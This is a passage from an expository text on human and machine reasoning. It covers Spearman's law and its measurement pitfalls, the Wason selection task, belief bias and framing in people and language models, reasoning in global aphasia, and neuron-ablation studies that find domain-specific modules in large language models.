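One danger is the way researchers split people into groups. A group with a narrow range of *g* will have weak correlations, because its members hardly differ in what the tests share. Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at 0.4 in the whole population, that *g* affects everyone's scores in exactly the same way, and that researchers can divide people by *g* itself. The correlations within the two groups then depend entirely on where they make the cut:

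| Cut | Correlation below the cut | Correlation above the cut |
|---|---|---|
| IQ 85 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| IQ 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IQ 115 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

There is no effect in this example, yet a cut at 115 seems to confirm the law and a cut at 85 seems to reverse it. Detterman and Daniel knew of this problem and found their pattern with and without a correction for it. Deary's team devised a way to form groups with similar spreads.

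Tests may also be too easy for able people. If most high scorers get nearly every question right, their scores barely differ even when their abilities do, and correlations fall. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, compare this to ranking weightlifters with moderate weights. They gave 25 high-ability and 20 low-ability boys harder tasks that required doing two tests at once, such as finding hidden shapes while listening for a changed note. The scores had more in common in the high-ability group, the opposite of what Spearman predicted. With so few boys the correlations are very imprecise, but the experiment shows that researchers need to check how difficult their tests are.

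In Tucker-Drob's simulations, adding easy questions to a test could create a false effect, so he used scores from a statistical model that accounts for how hard each question is. On that scale, a person whose ability is 10 points above a question's difficulty has a 75% chance of answering it correctly, whether the question is easy or hard. He also checked that scores did not bunch at the top or bottom.

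Even slightly lopsided test scores can create a false effect. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, found the pattern Spearman described in simulated tests with a long tail of high scores, and the reverse in tests with a long tail of low scores. The distortions were small enough for most researchers to ignore. Korneev and colleagues slightly stretched the lower half of a scale and squeezed the upper half, so that a score of −2 became −2.11 and a score of 2 became 1.91. Newer statistical methods still could not clearly distinguish the result from data with a real effect.

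Some people may also be ill, bored or confused by the instructions, which would lower all their scores together. Imagine two school classes in which any two tests would correlate at 0.4 if everyone tried. Everyone in the high-scoring class tries, but a random fifth of the pupils in the low-scoring class do not, and each of them loses 1.5 standard deviations on every test. Their lack of effort adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.5², or 0.36, to the variance of each test and to the covariance between any two. The correlation in that class becomes (0.4 + 0.36)/(1 + 0.36), or 0.56. In a battery of ten tests, the first component would account for 60% of the variance in the low-scoring class and 46% in the other, a larger gap than in the Irish data.

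Sorjonen and Melin tested this idea on simulated people, whose abilities depended on *g* in the same way at every level. When most people scored close to their true ability and a minority scored far below it, the data met all the modern criteria for the law in 81% of simulations. Better scaling of the tests does not solve this problem, because the scores accurately reflect how the pupils performed that day. Researchers would instead have to measure effort separately or test people again.

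The law may well hold on average, since many careful studies agree, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the size of the effect. If Detterman and Daniel's figures are right, tests correlate at 0.7 among people of low ability and 0.4 among people of high ability. A person's best and worst scores on ten tests would then be about 25 IQ points apart in the first group and 36 in the second, which is an easy difference to notice. One score would explain 49% of the variance in another in the low-ability group, but only 16% in the high-ability group. If the Irish figures are closer to the truth, those percentages are about 12% and 7%, and few teachers would see any difference. In either case the law describes groups, so it does not rule out someone like FB, the calendar savant, who had a very uneven profile and a low overall score.

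### Profiles of gifted people

Gifted people would have uneven profiles even if the law were false. An IQ of 130, which about 2% of people reach, is two standard deviations above average. But if ten tests correlate at 0.4, people's averages across them have a standard deviation of √0.46, or 0.68, so someone who averages 1.36 standard deviations above the mean on the tests has an IQ of 130. That person's scores will ordinarily vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.77. Their best score will typically be in the top 1% of the population and their worst at about the 57th percentile.

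Results from gifted children are similar. *WISC-IV Technical Report 3* (Williams, Weiss and Rolfhus, 2003) gives scores on a later version of the WISC for children already identified as gifted. The group's averages on several visual and reasoning subtests ranged from 12.7 to 13.8, or about 0.9 to 1.3 standard deviations above the population average. These scores are good but not extraordinary, and the children stood out because they did well on many tests together.

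Selecting people for one talent makes their profiles still more lopsided. If mathematical and verbal scores correlate at 0.6, children selected for scoring three standard deviations above average in mathematics will average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean verbally, which is the 96th percentile. Only about 7% of them will be as exceptional verbally as they are mathematically. The children are far better than most at both, but a teacher might think that their mathematical talent had come at the expense of language.

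Psychologists call such a difference between two abilities *tilt*. Coyle, Minnigh and colleagues (2025) found in *Tilt Increases at Higher Ability Levels* that the gap between mathematical and verbal scores on American college entrance tests was larger among people with higher *g*, whichever score was higher. This agrees with Spearman's law, but the result also depends on the tests' scales, since a gap of 100 points may not represent the same difference in ability at the top of a scale as in the middle.

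The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, provides evidence that tilt matters outside tests. Stanley gave a college entrance test to children of about twelve or thirteen because it could reveal wide differences between children who found their school tests too easy. In 2007 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 people who had taken the test by the age of 13 and had been followed for more than 25 years. All had been in roughly the top 1% for their age. Those who had been relatively better at mathematics were more likely to hold patents, while those with relatively stronger verbal ability were more likely to have published novels or other books. A single overall score would have hidden this difference in abilities, which was already measurable in childhood.

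## The Wason selection task: how content and wording change reasoning

Uneven test profiles show differences between skills, such as mathematics and vocabulary. But people's accuracy also varies a great deal among problems with the same logical form, depending on what the problems are about. Psychologists call this a content effect. The best-known example comes from a puzzle that the English psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966.

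### The four cards

Four cards lie on a table, showing D, F, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is "If one face of a card shows a D, its other face shows a 3." The task is to turn over only the cards that could show whether the rule is true of these four.

Only a card with a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would break the rule, so we can ask of each card whether it could be like that:

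- **D** could be, if the number on its back isn't 3. Turn it over.
- **F** could not be, whatever its number is.
- **3** could not be. A D on its back would fit the rule, and so would an F, because the rule doesn't say that only Ds have 3s.
- **7** could be, if it has a D on its back. Turn it over.

The answer is D and 7. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students Wason tested got it right. Another 46% chose the two cards the rule mentions, and 33% chose only the first of them.

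Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 later experiments:

| Kind of rule | Experiments | Chose the correct pair | Chose the two cards the rule mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, like the one above | 104 | 19% | 39% |
| Everyday, such as how people travel to a city | 44 | 29% | 37% |
| Deontic, about what people may or must do | 80 | 64% | 19% |

These percentages exclude everyone who didn't give one of the four most common answers, so the true success rates are lower. In one large experiment with an abstract rule, about 9% of the included participants answered correctly, but only 6% of all 351 participants did.

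The error is hard to get rid of. Wason explained to some people, with examples, that they should not read the rule backwards, but very few of them then gave a completely correct answer (*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*). Mathematical training helps, but even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract problems in a study cited by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*.

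### Checking for underage drinkers

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox of the University of Florida asked students to imagine being a police officer in a bar. The rule was "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19." Each of the four cards stood for a customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides showed beer, Coke, 22 and 16. The officer needs to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, which correspond to the D and 7 cards. According to Nautilus, about 75% of the students chose these two cards.

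In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient*, Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) gave 65 selection problems to 37 healthy people. The participants solved about 70% of the problems about social agreements or safety precautions, but fewer than 35% of those with other rules. Since the same people tried both kinds, the difference isn't due to cleverer people getting the easier version. The same person therefore seems to have a logical skill when reasoning about some rules and to lack it with others.

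### Memory, permission and cheating

The simplest explanation is that students are familiar with underage drinking and can remember an example of the rule being broken. In 1972, British people did well when the rule, about postage on sealed envelopes, resembled a real post office rule. *Psychology Classics* (2012) describes this experiment and the conflicting results that followed, including Griggs and Cox's failure to replicate the result with American students, who didn't know of such a rule.

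But memory can't be the whole explanation. Stone and colleagues report that 65–80% of people succeed with rules about social agreements even when the rules come from an unfamiliar culture, while familiar rules that only describe the world remain difficult.

In 1985 Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn a general schema for permission from many experiences of needing to satisfy a condition before doing something. One rule in the schema is that the action must not be taken if the condition isn't met, which would lead people to check the 16-year-old. They tested this with a rule that had almost no content, "If one is to take action A, then one must first satisfy precondition P", and 61% of people were correct, compared with 19% for an abstract card rule. Nobody has memories of action A, so this result is good evidence that people use something more general than remembered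 examples.

Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed a more specialised ability. Cooperation can only evolve if people notice those who take a benefit without giving what is required in return, so she argued that natural selection has given us mental procedures for detecting cheaters. Her theory predicts that people will sometimes look for cheaters even when doing so gives the logically wrong answer. Take the rule "If you fill up the tank, then you may borrow my car." As a plain conditional, only someone who filled the tank and didn't get the car would break it. But in Cosmides's experiments with reversed rules of this kind, most people looked for the cheater, who in this example is the person who borrowed the car without filling the tank.

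This is strong evidence that people can succeed on the task without using logic. It is weaker evidence for cheater detection in particular, because a permission schema would direct attention to the same person.

The case of patient R.M. allows a better comparison of the two theories. A bicycle accident had damaged the front of his brain and both temporal lobes, disconnecting the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, on both sides. Stone and colleagues gave him social rules ("If you borrow my car, then you have to fill up the tank") and precautions ("If you work with toxic chemicals, then you have to wear a safety mask"). Both kinds of rule state what a person must do before or while doing something else, so a single permission schema should handle them equally well.

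R.M. solved 70% of the precaution problems, about as many as healthy people, but only 39% of the social ones. This gap of 31 percentage points is about 2.6 standard deviations from the healthy average of 1 point (standard deviation 11.5). The usual objection to a single dissociation, that one task may simply be harder, is weak here because healthy people found the two sets equally hard. Two other patients with overlapping damage showed almost no gap.

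But R.M. tried only 41 of these problems, and luck alone would produce a gap as large as his about one time in twenty. Stone and colleagues also had no patient with the opposite pattern. His case suggests that one kind of reasoning can be impaired in an adult while the other is spared, regardless of whether evolution or experience first separated them.

Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) gave 112 people 70 problems about social rules, precautions and arbitrary rules. In apparent contrast to the previous result, people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, which correlated with *g*, summarised their accuracy. But correlated scores are compatible with separate parts, as with the cars described earlier.

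### Relevance and probability

Other psychologists doubt that people need any special procedure for social rules. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that people work out what a rule implies until they find something that seems relevant enough, then choose cards on that basis. An underage drinker is an obvious and important thing to look for, while a D with a 7 on its back is neither unless the story gives someone a reason to care about it. The three researchers made the task much easier for some purely descriptive rules by supplying such a reason, and neither a permission schema nor cheater detection would explain that improvement. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) defended specialised systems in reply. The relevance account also doesn't obviously explain why safety rules should remain relevant to R.M. when social rules do not.

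Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater suggested in 1994 that the usual answer to the abstract problem may be sensible. Outside the laboratory, people seldom test rules on just four cases. They look for evidence about the world in general, where most things a rule mentions are rare. To check whether a food makes people ill, for example, asking sick people what they ate is useful, but asking healthy people mostly wastes time.

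A simplified version of their calculation shows how this works. Suppose that 10% of cards have a D and 20% have a 3, and that two possibilities are equally likely at the start: either every D goes with a 3, or letters and numbers are unrelated. If the rule holds, half of the cards with a 3 will have a D on the back. If it doesn't, only a tenth will. Turning over the 3 is therefore quite informative. A 7 will have a D on the back 0% of the time in one case and 10% in the other, so it usually reveals nothing new. The table gives the average information from each card in bits, where one bit would settle the question completely, next to the choices of the 351 people in the experiment mentioned above:

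| Card | Average information | People who chose a card of this type |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.61 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 49% |
| 7 | 0.05 | 26% |
| F | 0.01 | 19% |

The order is the same in both columns. But the instructions ask about four particular cards, so people who reason this way are giving a good answer to a different question.

Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task and tried to eliminate most of them. They simulated each experiment 10,000 times, assuming that people chose each card independently. Real choices were more predictable than the simulated ones because people choose certain combinations of cards. This rules out theories in which people decide on each card separately. Oaksford and Chater's theory allows for combinations but doesn't predict how common each one is, so Ragni and colleagues set it aside without refuting it. They preferred a 1970 theory in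 which people differ in how well they grasp the importance of falsifying a rule. Critics quoted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) objected that this model often fails to fit the data and that the field is still far from reducing the number of theories.

### Do the versions have the same logical form?

The card rule and the drinking rule both have the form "if *p*, then *q*", and in both the correct cards are *p* and not-*q*. But in Wason's version the task is to find out whether the rule is true, whereas in the drinking version the rule is not in doubt and the officer only has to catch people breaking it. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the law without making it false.

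This difference probably explains part of the effect, because it means people don't have to realise that a rule can be tested by trying to refute it. But it can't explain all of it, because a clerical problem Cosmides used is still hard, even though it contains the word "must" and asks people to find violations. Its rule is that a student's documents must carry a certain code if the student has a certain grade. Some of the difficult rules in Stone and colleagues' set were also prescriptions.

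Most people may have learned, or inherited, several narrow skills that give the logically correct answer in the situations where they usually need them, and may never have had a general skill at conditional logic. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that they have such a general skill and that abstract symbols prevent them from using it.

### Believable conclusions

The versions of a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, are easier to match. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these examples:

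- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.
- All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects.

The two arguments have the same form and are both invalid, since needing water doesn't make something a flower. Yet the argument about roses is much easier to accept because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this effect belief bias.

Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured it in 1983. Averaged over their three experiments, people accepted these percentages of arguments as valid:

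| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Lampinen and colleagues quote a figure of about 90% for invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which is closer to the result of a single experiment than to this average. Several later studies have replicated the bias, but their explanations of it differ. In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to answer "valid" but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

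### Lives saved and lives lost

In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman changed only the wording of a choice. They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. The options were the same, but only 22% of this group preferred the certain one.

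*CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found this framing effect to be robust and moderate in size. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples in 2014 and found an effect about half as large as the original.

Even here the two wordings may not mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved. When the psychologist David Mandel specified that exactly 200 would be saved or exactly 400 would die, the effect disappeared. Some people who seem irrational in this experiment may have understood the sentences differently from the experimenters.

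### The first results from language models

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether language models share these human patterns. They wrote new problems, so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and gave them to people and to several models of the time, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. There were three tasks:

1. **Simple inference.** "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." had to be completed with "seas are smaller than puddles" or "seas are bigger than puddles". People and models were both highly accurate, and false premises made no significant difference to either.
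2. **Syllogisms.** People and all the models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model mostly followed belief, whatever the logic.
3. **The Wason task.** Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. People did no better than that overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people, and they too did better with realistic rules.

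The models were also less confident about the inferences and syllogisms that took people longer to answer. Lampinen and colleagues suggested that the models may have copied the mistakes in human writing, or learned independently that relying on beliefs usually helps to predict text, since most text is believable. Either way, a network with no evolved procedures for detecting cheaters showed a content effect on the Wason task. This makes the content effect weaker evidence that people have such procedures, though it doesn't show that they lack them.

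### What has changed in reasoning models

Developers now train many models to work through a problem before answering. In the best of these models, belief has almost no effect on syllogisms any more. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, some with invented words such as "blargs" and some with the premises in reverse order. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 100% right when logic agreed with belief and 99.2% when it didn't. Its answers to all four versions of the same problem agreed 99% of the time, compared with 52% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

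The study also reports belief biases of up to 47 percentage points in weaker models, but much of this may come from the choice of problems. Poddar and colleagues grouped nonsense conclusions with unbelievable ones. By my count from their totals, 64 of the 82 problems in which logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, while 58 of the 78 in which they "conflicted" were valid. A model that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent bias of 52 points.

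Qwen3-Next Thinking, a model trained to reason, accepted only 43% of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones. If it did this regardless of content, its apparent bias would be about 30 points, close to the reported 28. It seems to have been too reluctant to call arguments valid, rather than misled by beliefs.

The Wason task still produces a large effect. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared rules such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves" with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers, using 80 problems of each kind:

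| Model | Trained to reason | Correct on "must" rules | Correct on arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | yes | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | yes | 98.8% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | yes | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | yes | 67.5% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 62.5% | 52.5% |

All the models did much better on arbitrary rules than people usually do, but the reasoning models still had a gap of 27 to 45 points between the two kinds of rule. The human gap in Ragni and colleagues' meta-analysis was 45 points. The glove rule both makes sense and contains "must", while the arbitrary rules do neither, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these helped. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

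Some of the errors also resembled those people make. People tend to choose the cards a rule mentions even when the rule contains "not", which psychologists call matching bias. This can lead them to a correct card, such as the 3 for the rule "If a card has a D, then it does not have a 3". On "must" rules, gpt-oss-20b chose the correct card for the second half of the rule 95% of the time when that half contained "not", and 55% of the time when neither half did. A model that understood "not" better would have shown a smaller difference.

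### Framing in language models

Framing effects have shrunk in some tests but not in others. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) offered gambles with stated odds and payoffs to 20 models and 360 people. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose similarly whether the gambles were worded as gains or losses. The wording affected conversational models more than it affected people. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference between the two kinds of model.

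Models that answer at once can be extremely sensitive to wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used scenarios like Tversky and Kahneman's and told the models to reply directly. Describing outcomes as losses rather than gains reduced the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the share fell from 100% to 38%. When the models could first read four cards with more details about the options, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards also gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so GPT-4.1 may have become more cautious without becoming less sensitive to wording.

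Wording still affects reasoning models when a question has no calculable answer. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for yes, no or uncertain advice about medical, financial, legal and career decisions. Replacing "a 60% chance of success" with "a 40% chance of not succeeding" changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The figure was 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hardly any answers switched between yes and no (0.63%). When the wording emphasised failure, most changes were from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain".

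In a follow-up with three models, changing the wording produced more disagreement than repeating the same wording, so the changes were not just random variation. Putting the probabilities into a standard form cut the rate of change in that follow-up from 34.2% to 6.7%. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports a similar contrast. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 showed framing effects in worded scenarios, but when the same kind of choice was purely mathematical, both calculated that the options were equal and gave that answer every time.

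### Missing competence or a limit on performance

A content effect alone can't show whether a person or model lacks a skill or has it but fails to use it. One way to find out is to keep the content fixed and change the logic. In the 1983 experiments, people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 18 percentage points when the conclusions were believable and by 46 points when they weren't. They were biased, but logic affected their answers in both cases, so they had some of the competence. Chinchilla's answers depended mostly on whether the conclusion was believable, for both valid and invalid arguments, so it gave much less evidence of having any.

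Another way is to improve the conditions without explaining the principle. In a 1970 experiment, Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird let people make a series of choices in a simplified version of the card task and see each result. Nearly everyone began by choosing cards that could confirm the rule. They soon saw that possible counterexamples mattered, and all of them then chose every possible counterexample. People who fail the standard task can evidently grasp the idea, but they rarely think of it unprompted. Stone and colleagues report that success on abstract rules stays low even when people are taught logic or paid for correct answers, so the failure is more than a slip.

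Researchers can also examine the internal workings of language models. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that traced how models handle syllogisms and found reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on content but are entangled with knowledge about the world. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the same study as finding that separate components carrying beliefs interfere with the reasoning. In those models, belief bias looks like a limit on performance. Both 2026 papers work around this bias by checking arguments with formal logic software, which makes the whole system more reliable but doesn't show that the language model has improved.

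Framing needs a different standard. The error is choosing differently when only the wording has changed, since neither the gamble nor the certain option is more correct. The calculations by GPT-4o and o3 show that they can recognise two options as equal. When the problem is put in ordinary language, they don't reliably do the calculation, and people who can multiply 600 by one third often don't either.

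We should also judge people and models by the same standard on the Wason task. Qwen3 32B solved 60% of the arbitrary problems, far more than it would have by guessing, and nearly all of the "must" problems. If we say that a mathematician who solves fewer than half of the abstract problems can reason but makes mistakes, we should say the same of Qwen3. Its success with nurses and gloves might come from familiarity with such rules instead of logic, but so might the success of the students who solved the underage drinking problem.

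## Language and reasoning in aphasia and in damaged language models

The syllogisms and card puzzles in the last section were all given in words, so a wrong answer might reflect trouble with either the reasoning or the language. Researchers can separate the two by studying people with global aphasia, the most severe form of aphasia, in which brain damage leaves a person almost unable to speak or understand speech. Some of them can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what caused an event.

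### Calculating without grammar

Varley, Klessinger and Romanowski (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with extensive damage to the left hemisphere, which handles language in most people. Mind Hacks' *Abstract structure need not be based on language* (2005) highlights that the men had trouble telling "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but could tell 112 − 45 from 45 − 112. Order changes the meaning in both pairs, so the men had not simply lost the ability to track order. They could also solve sums with brackets, in which one calculation sits inside another much as a clause sits inside a sentence.

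*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* gives language scores for two people with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R. Neither could name any of the pictures aloud. In writing, S.A. named 24 of 60 and P.R. named two. Yet both could judge whether a pictured event was plausible, which required working out who was doing what to whom. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that S.A. could also reason about causes and about other people's beliefs.

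More recently, Kean (2026) reports that patients with severe aphasia performed normally on logic tasks. MIT's *Separating logic and language* describes how researchers tested two such patients without using words. The patients saw two lists of numbers and had to find the rule that turned one into the other, such as removing every number above a certain value, then apply it to new lists. In a simple example from the New York Times (2024), someone who has seen 123 paired with 321 should pair 456 with 654. According to a summary by Kean (2024), both aphasic participants scored significantly above average on one logic task with published norms.

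The opposite pattern also occurs. In 1991 Lisa Cipolotti and her colleagues described C.G., an Italian woman who had kept the accounts of her family's hotel. After a stroke she could still speak and understand well, but she could not deal with any number above four. Her case and those of Varley's patients form a double dissociation between language and arithmetic.

Aphasia sometimes impairs part of arithmetic. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who could still add and subtract fairly well but was severely impaired at multiplication and division, probably because people learn multiplication tables as strings of words. She also made a mistake typical of children, taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column instead of borrowing. This method gives 25 instead of 15 for 52 − 37.

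### How much language the patients had kept

Some researchers doubt that these patients had lost enough language to settle the question. S.A. and P.R. had severe trouble with grammar but matched words to pictures well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that patients like them may still have inner speech. In that study, such patients did relatively well on the reasoning tasks too, while people who could neither produce meaningful language nor understand simple words did badly.

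This is a good objection to the claim that people can reason without any language. The cases are much stronger evidence that people can reason without grammar. But the patients who reasoned badly don't show that reasoning needs words, because a large stroke may damage separate brain areas for language and reasoning.

*Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* summarises an old view, held by the neurologist Henry Head, that aphasia is a defect in using symbols of any kind, verbal or not. Numerals are symbols, so patients with aphasia who can still calculate count against Head's version of it.

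Varley's patients, like RG, had learned their skills before the brain damage. Learning arithmetic might therefore still depend on language, as The Psychologist, a British magazine, pointed out. Their brains might also have reorganised after the injury. *Differentiating core and co-opted mechanisms in calculation* raises this possibility to explain why severely aphasic people can calculate even though some scans of healthy people suggest that calculation uses language areas.

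### The language network

Brain scans of healthy people help address the worry about reorganisation after brain damage. To find a person's language areas, researchers compare brain activity while the person reads sentences and while they read lists of invented words. The areas that respond more to the sentences make up the language network. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, list the network's main features: it responds to both grammar and word meaning, to both speech and writing, and in much the same way across languages.

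The language network is strongly active when people understand a sentence but not when they do arithmetic or hold information in memory, according to *Language and thought are not the same thing*. Evelina Fedorenko of MIT, who has led much of this research, told Scientific American that she had looked for a brain region that handles nested structures in both language and other kinds of thought, but there wasn't one. In Kean's study, working out a rule from examples engaged the multiple demand network, a set of areas active during many kinds of difficult task. Deduction engaged areas outside both this network and the language network.

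Brain scans and patient studies make up for each other's weaknesses. Activity in a scan, for example, does not prove that an area is necessary. The language network becomes active when healthy people judge pictured events, yet the patients S.A. and P.R. could judge them with most of that network destroyed.

Hanna and colleagues note that some critics think the idea of a separate language network relies too heavily on this kind of scan, and that others question whether researchers can separate the form of language from its use at all. Fedorenko and her colleagues also argue that language exists mainly for communication, an idea Noam Chomsky has rejected.

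### Formal and functional competence

In 2024 Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and their colleagues applied this research to language models. They divided linguistic competence into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, including word endings, grammar and the choice of words. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. The sentence "Paris is the capital of Italy" has no formal errors, but it is a functional failure because it is false.

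The distinction gives a reason to doubt one form of the bundle assumption, that a fluent machine can also reason. Fluent machines seem intelligent because healthy adults who speak fluently can usually also reason. But global aphasia shows that people can still reason after losing most of their language, and there was never much basis for expecting the two abilities to occur together in machines.

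Mahowald and his colleagues judged that language models had excellent formal competence but much weaker functional competence. That judgement fitted the models of 2023, which often reasoned badly and got facts wrong, but it is now out of date. Developers have since trained models intensively in reasoning, and the best ones make almost no mistakes on syllogisms like those in the last section.

They also suggested that models might reason better if they had separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, as brains seem to. Developers could build this separation in, or it could emerge during training. Researchers can check whether it has emerged by examining a model's internal workings, regardless of how well the model scores on tests.

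### Finding the neurons behind a task

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, carried out the largest test of this kind. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. To find the neurons that mattered for each task, they used a method called attribution patching. A neuron here is a simple unit whose activity is a number. The method works as follows:

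1. Write pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".
2. Run the model on both and record the activity of every neuron. Suppose that one neuron's activity is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key".
3. Calculate how much a small change in that neuron's activity would shift the model's preference for "are" over "is". Suppose that each extra unit of activity raises the preference by 0.4.
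4. Multiply the difference in activity by this effect. The neuron scores (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4, or 0.6. A neuron that responds differently to "keys" and "key" but doesn't affect the choice of verb scores zero.
5. Add up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in the task, and keep the top 0.1% of neurons. This left between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

The researchers then measured the overlap between each pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

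If two tasks each have 2,000 top neurons in a model with two million, an overlap of 12.9% means they share about 460 neurons, and an overlap of 3.0% means they share about 120. Two random sets of that size would share about two on average. The domains are therefore largely separate, but even unrelated tasks share far more neurons than expected by chance.

### Testing the neurons by ablation

Attribution patching only estimates what a neuron does, because it assumes that large changes in activity have the same proportional effect as small ones. Han and colleagues checked the estimates by ablation, which means disabling or replacing chosen units to see which abilities suffer. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did another, gave each neuron the activity it would have had on the altered version of the problem, such as "key" in place of "keys".

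Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different ones. The table shows the effect of interfering with neurons from each domain:

| Neurons from | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
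| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, so the case for a separate social part is the weakest.

The drops also look larger than they would after ordinary damage, because the researchers fed the neurons information that pointed to the wrong answer. When they instead set the neurons to their average activity in one model, within-domain accuracy on formal reasoning fell by 8 points rather than 33, though accuracy in other domains still fell much less.

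In a separate demonstration, a model was asked how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept cool. It made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when its main language neurons were set to zero, and it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its main physical-reasoning neurons were set to zero instead. This closely parallels aphasia with preserved reasoning, although it is one example rather than a measured result.

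Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons merely reflected vocabulary, since the physical tasks mention objects and the social ones mention people. They ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that represents such words but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Grouping the tasks by similarity of wording also matched the four domains much less closely than grouping them by neurons.

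Another weakness, harder to dismiss, is that some of the tasks are nearly the same. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word like "this" or "those", and several arithmetic tasks present the same kind of sum in digits and in words. Such similar tasks are bound to share neurons, which raises the average overlap within a domain.

### A more mixed result

Hanna and colleagues had asked a similar question about five smaller models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and got a less clear-cut answer. They compared circuits, which are small sets of connections that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model. To test a circuit, the researchers run the model on a problem but give every connection outside the circuit the signals from an altered problem. If the circuit contains everything the task needs, the model's answer hardly changes. They looked for the smallest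 circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

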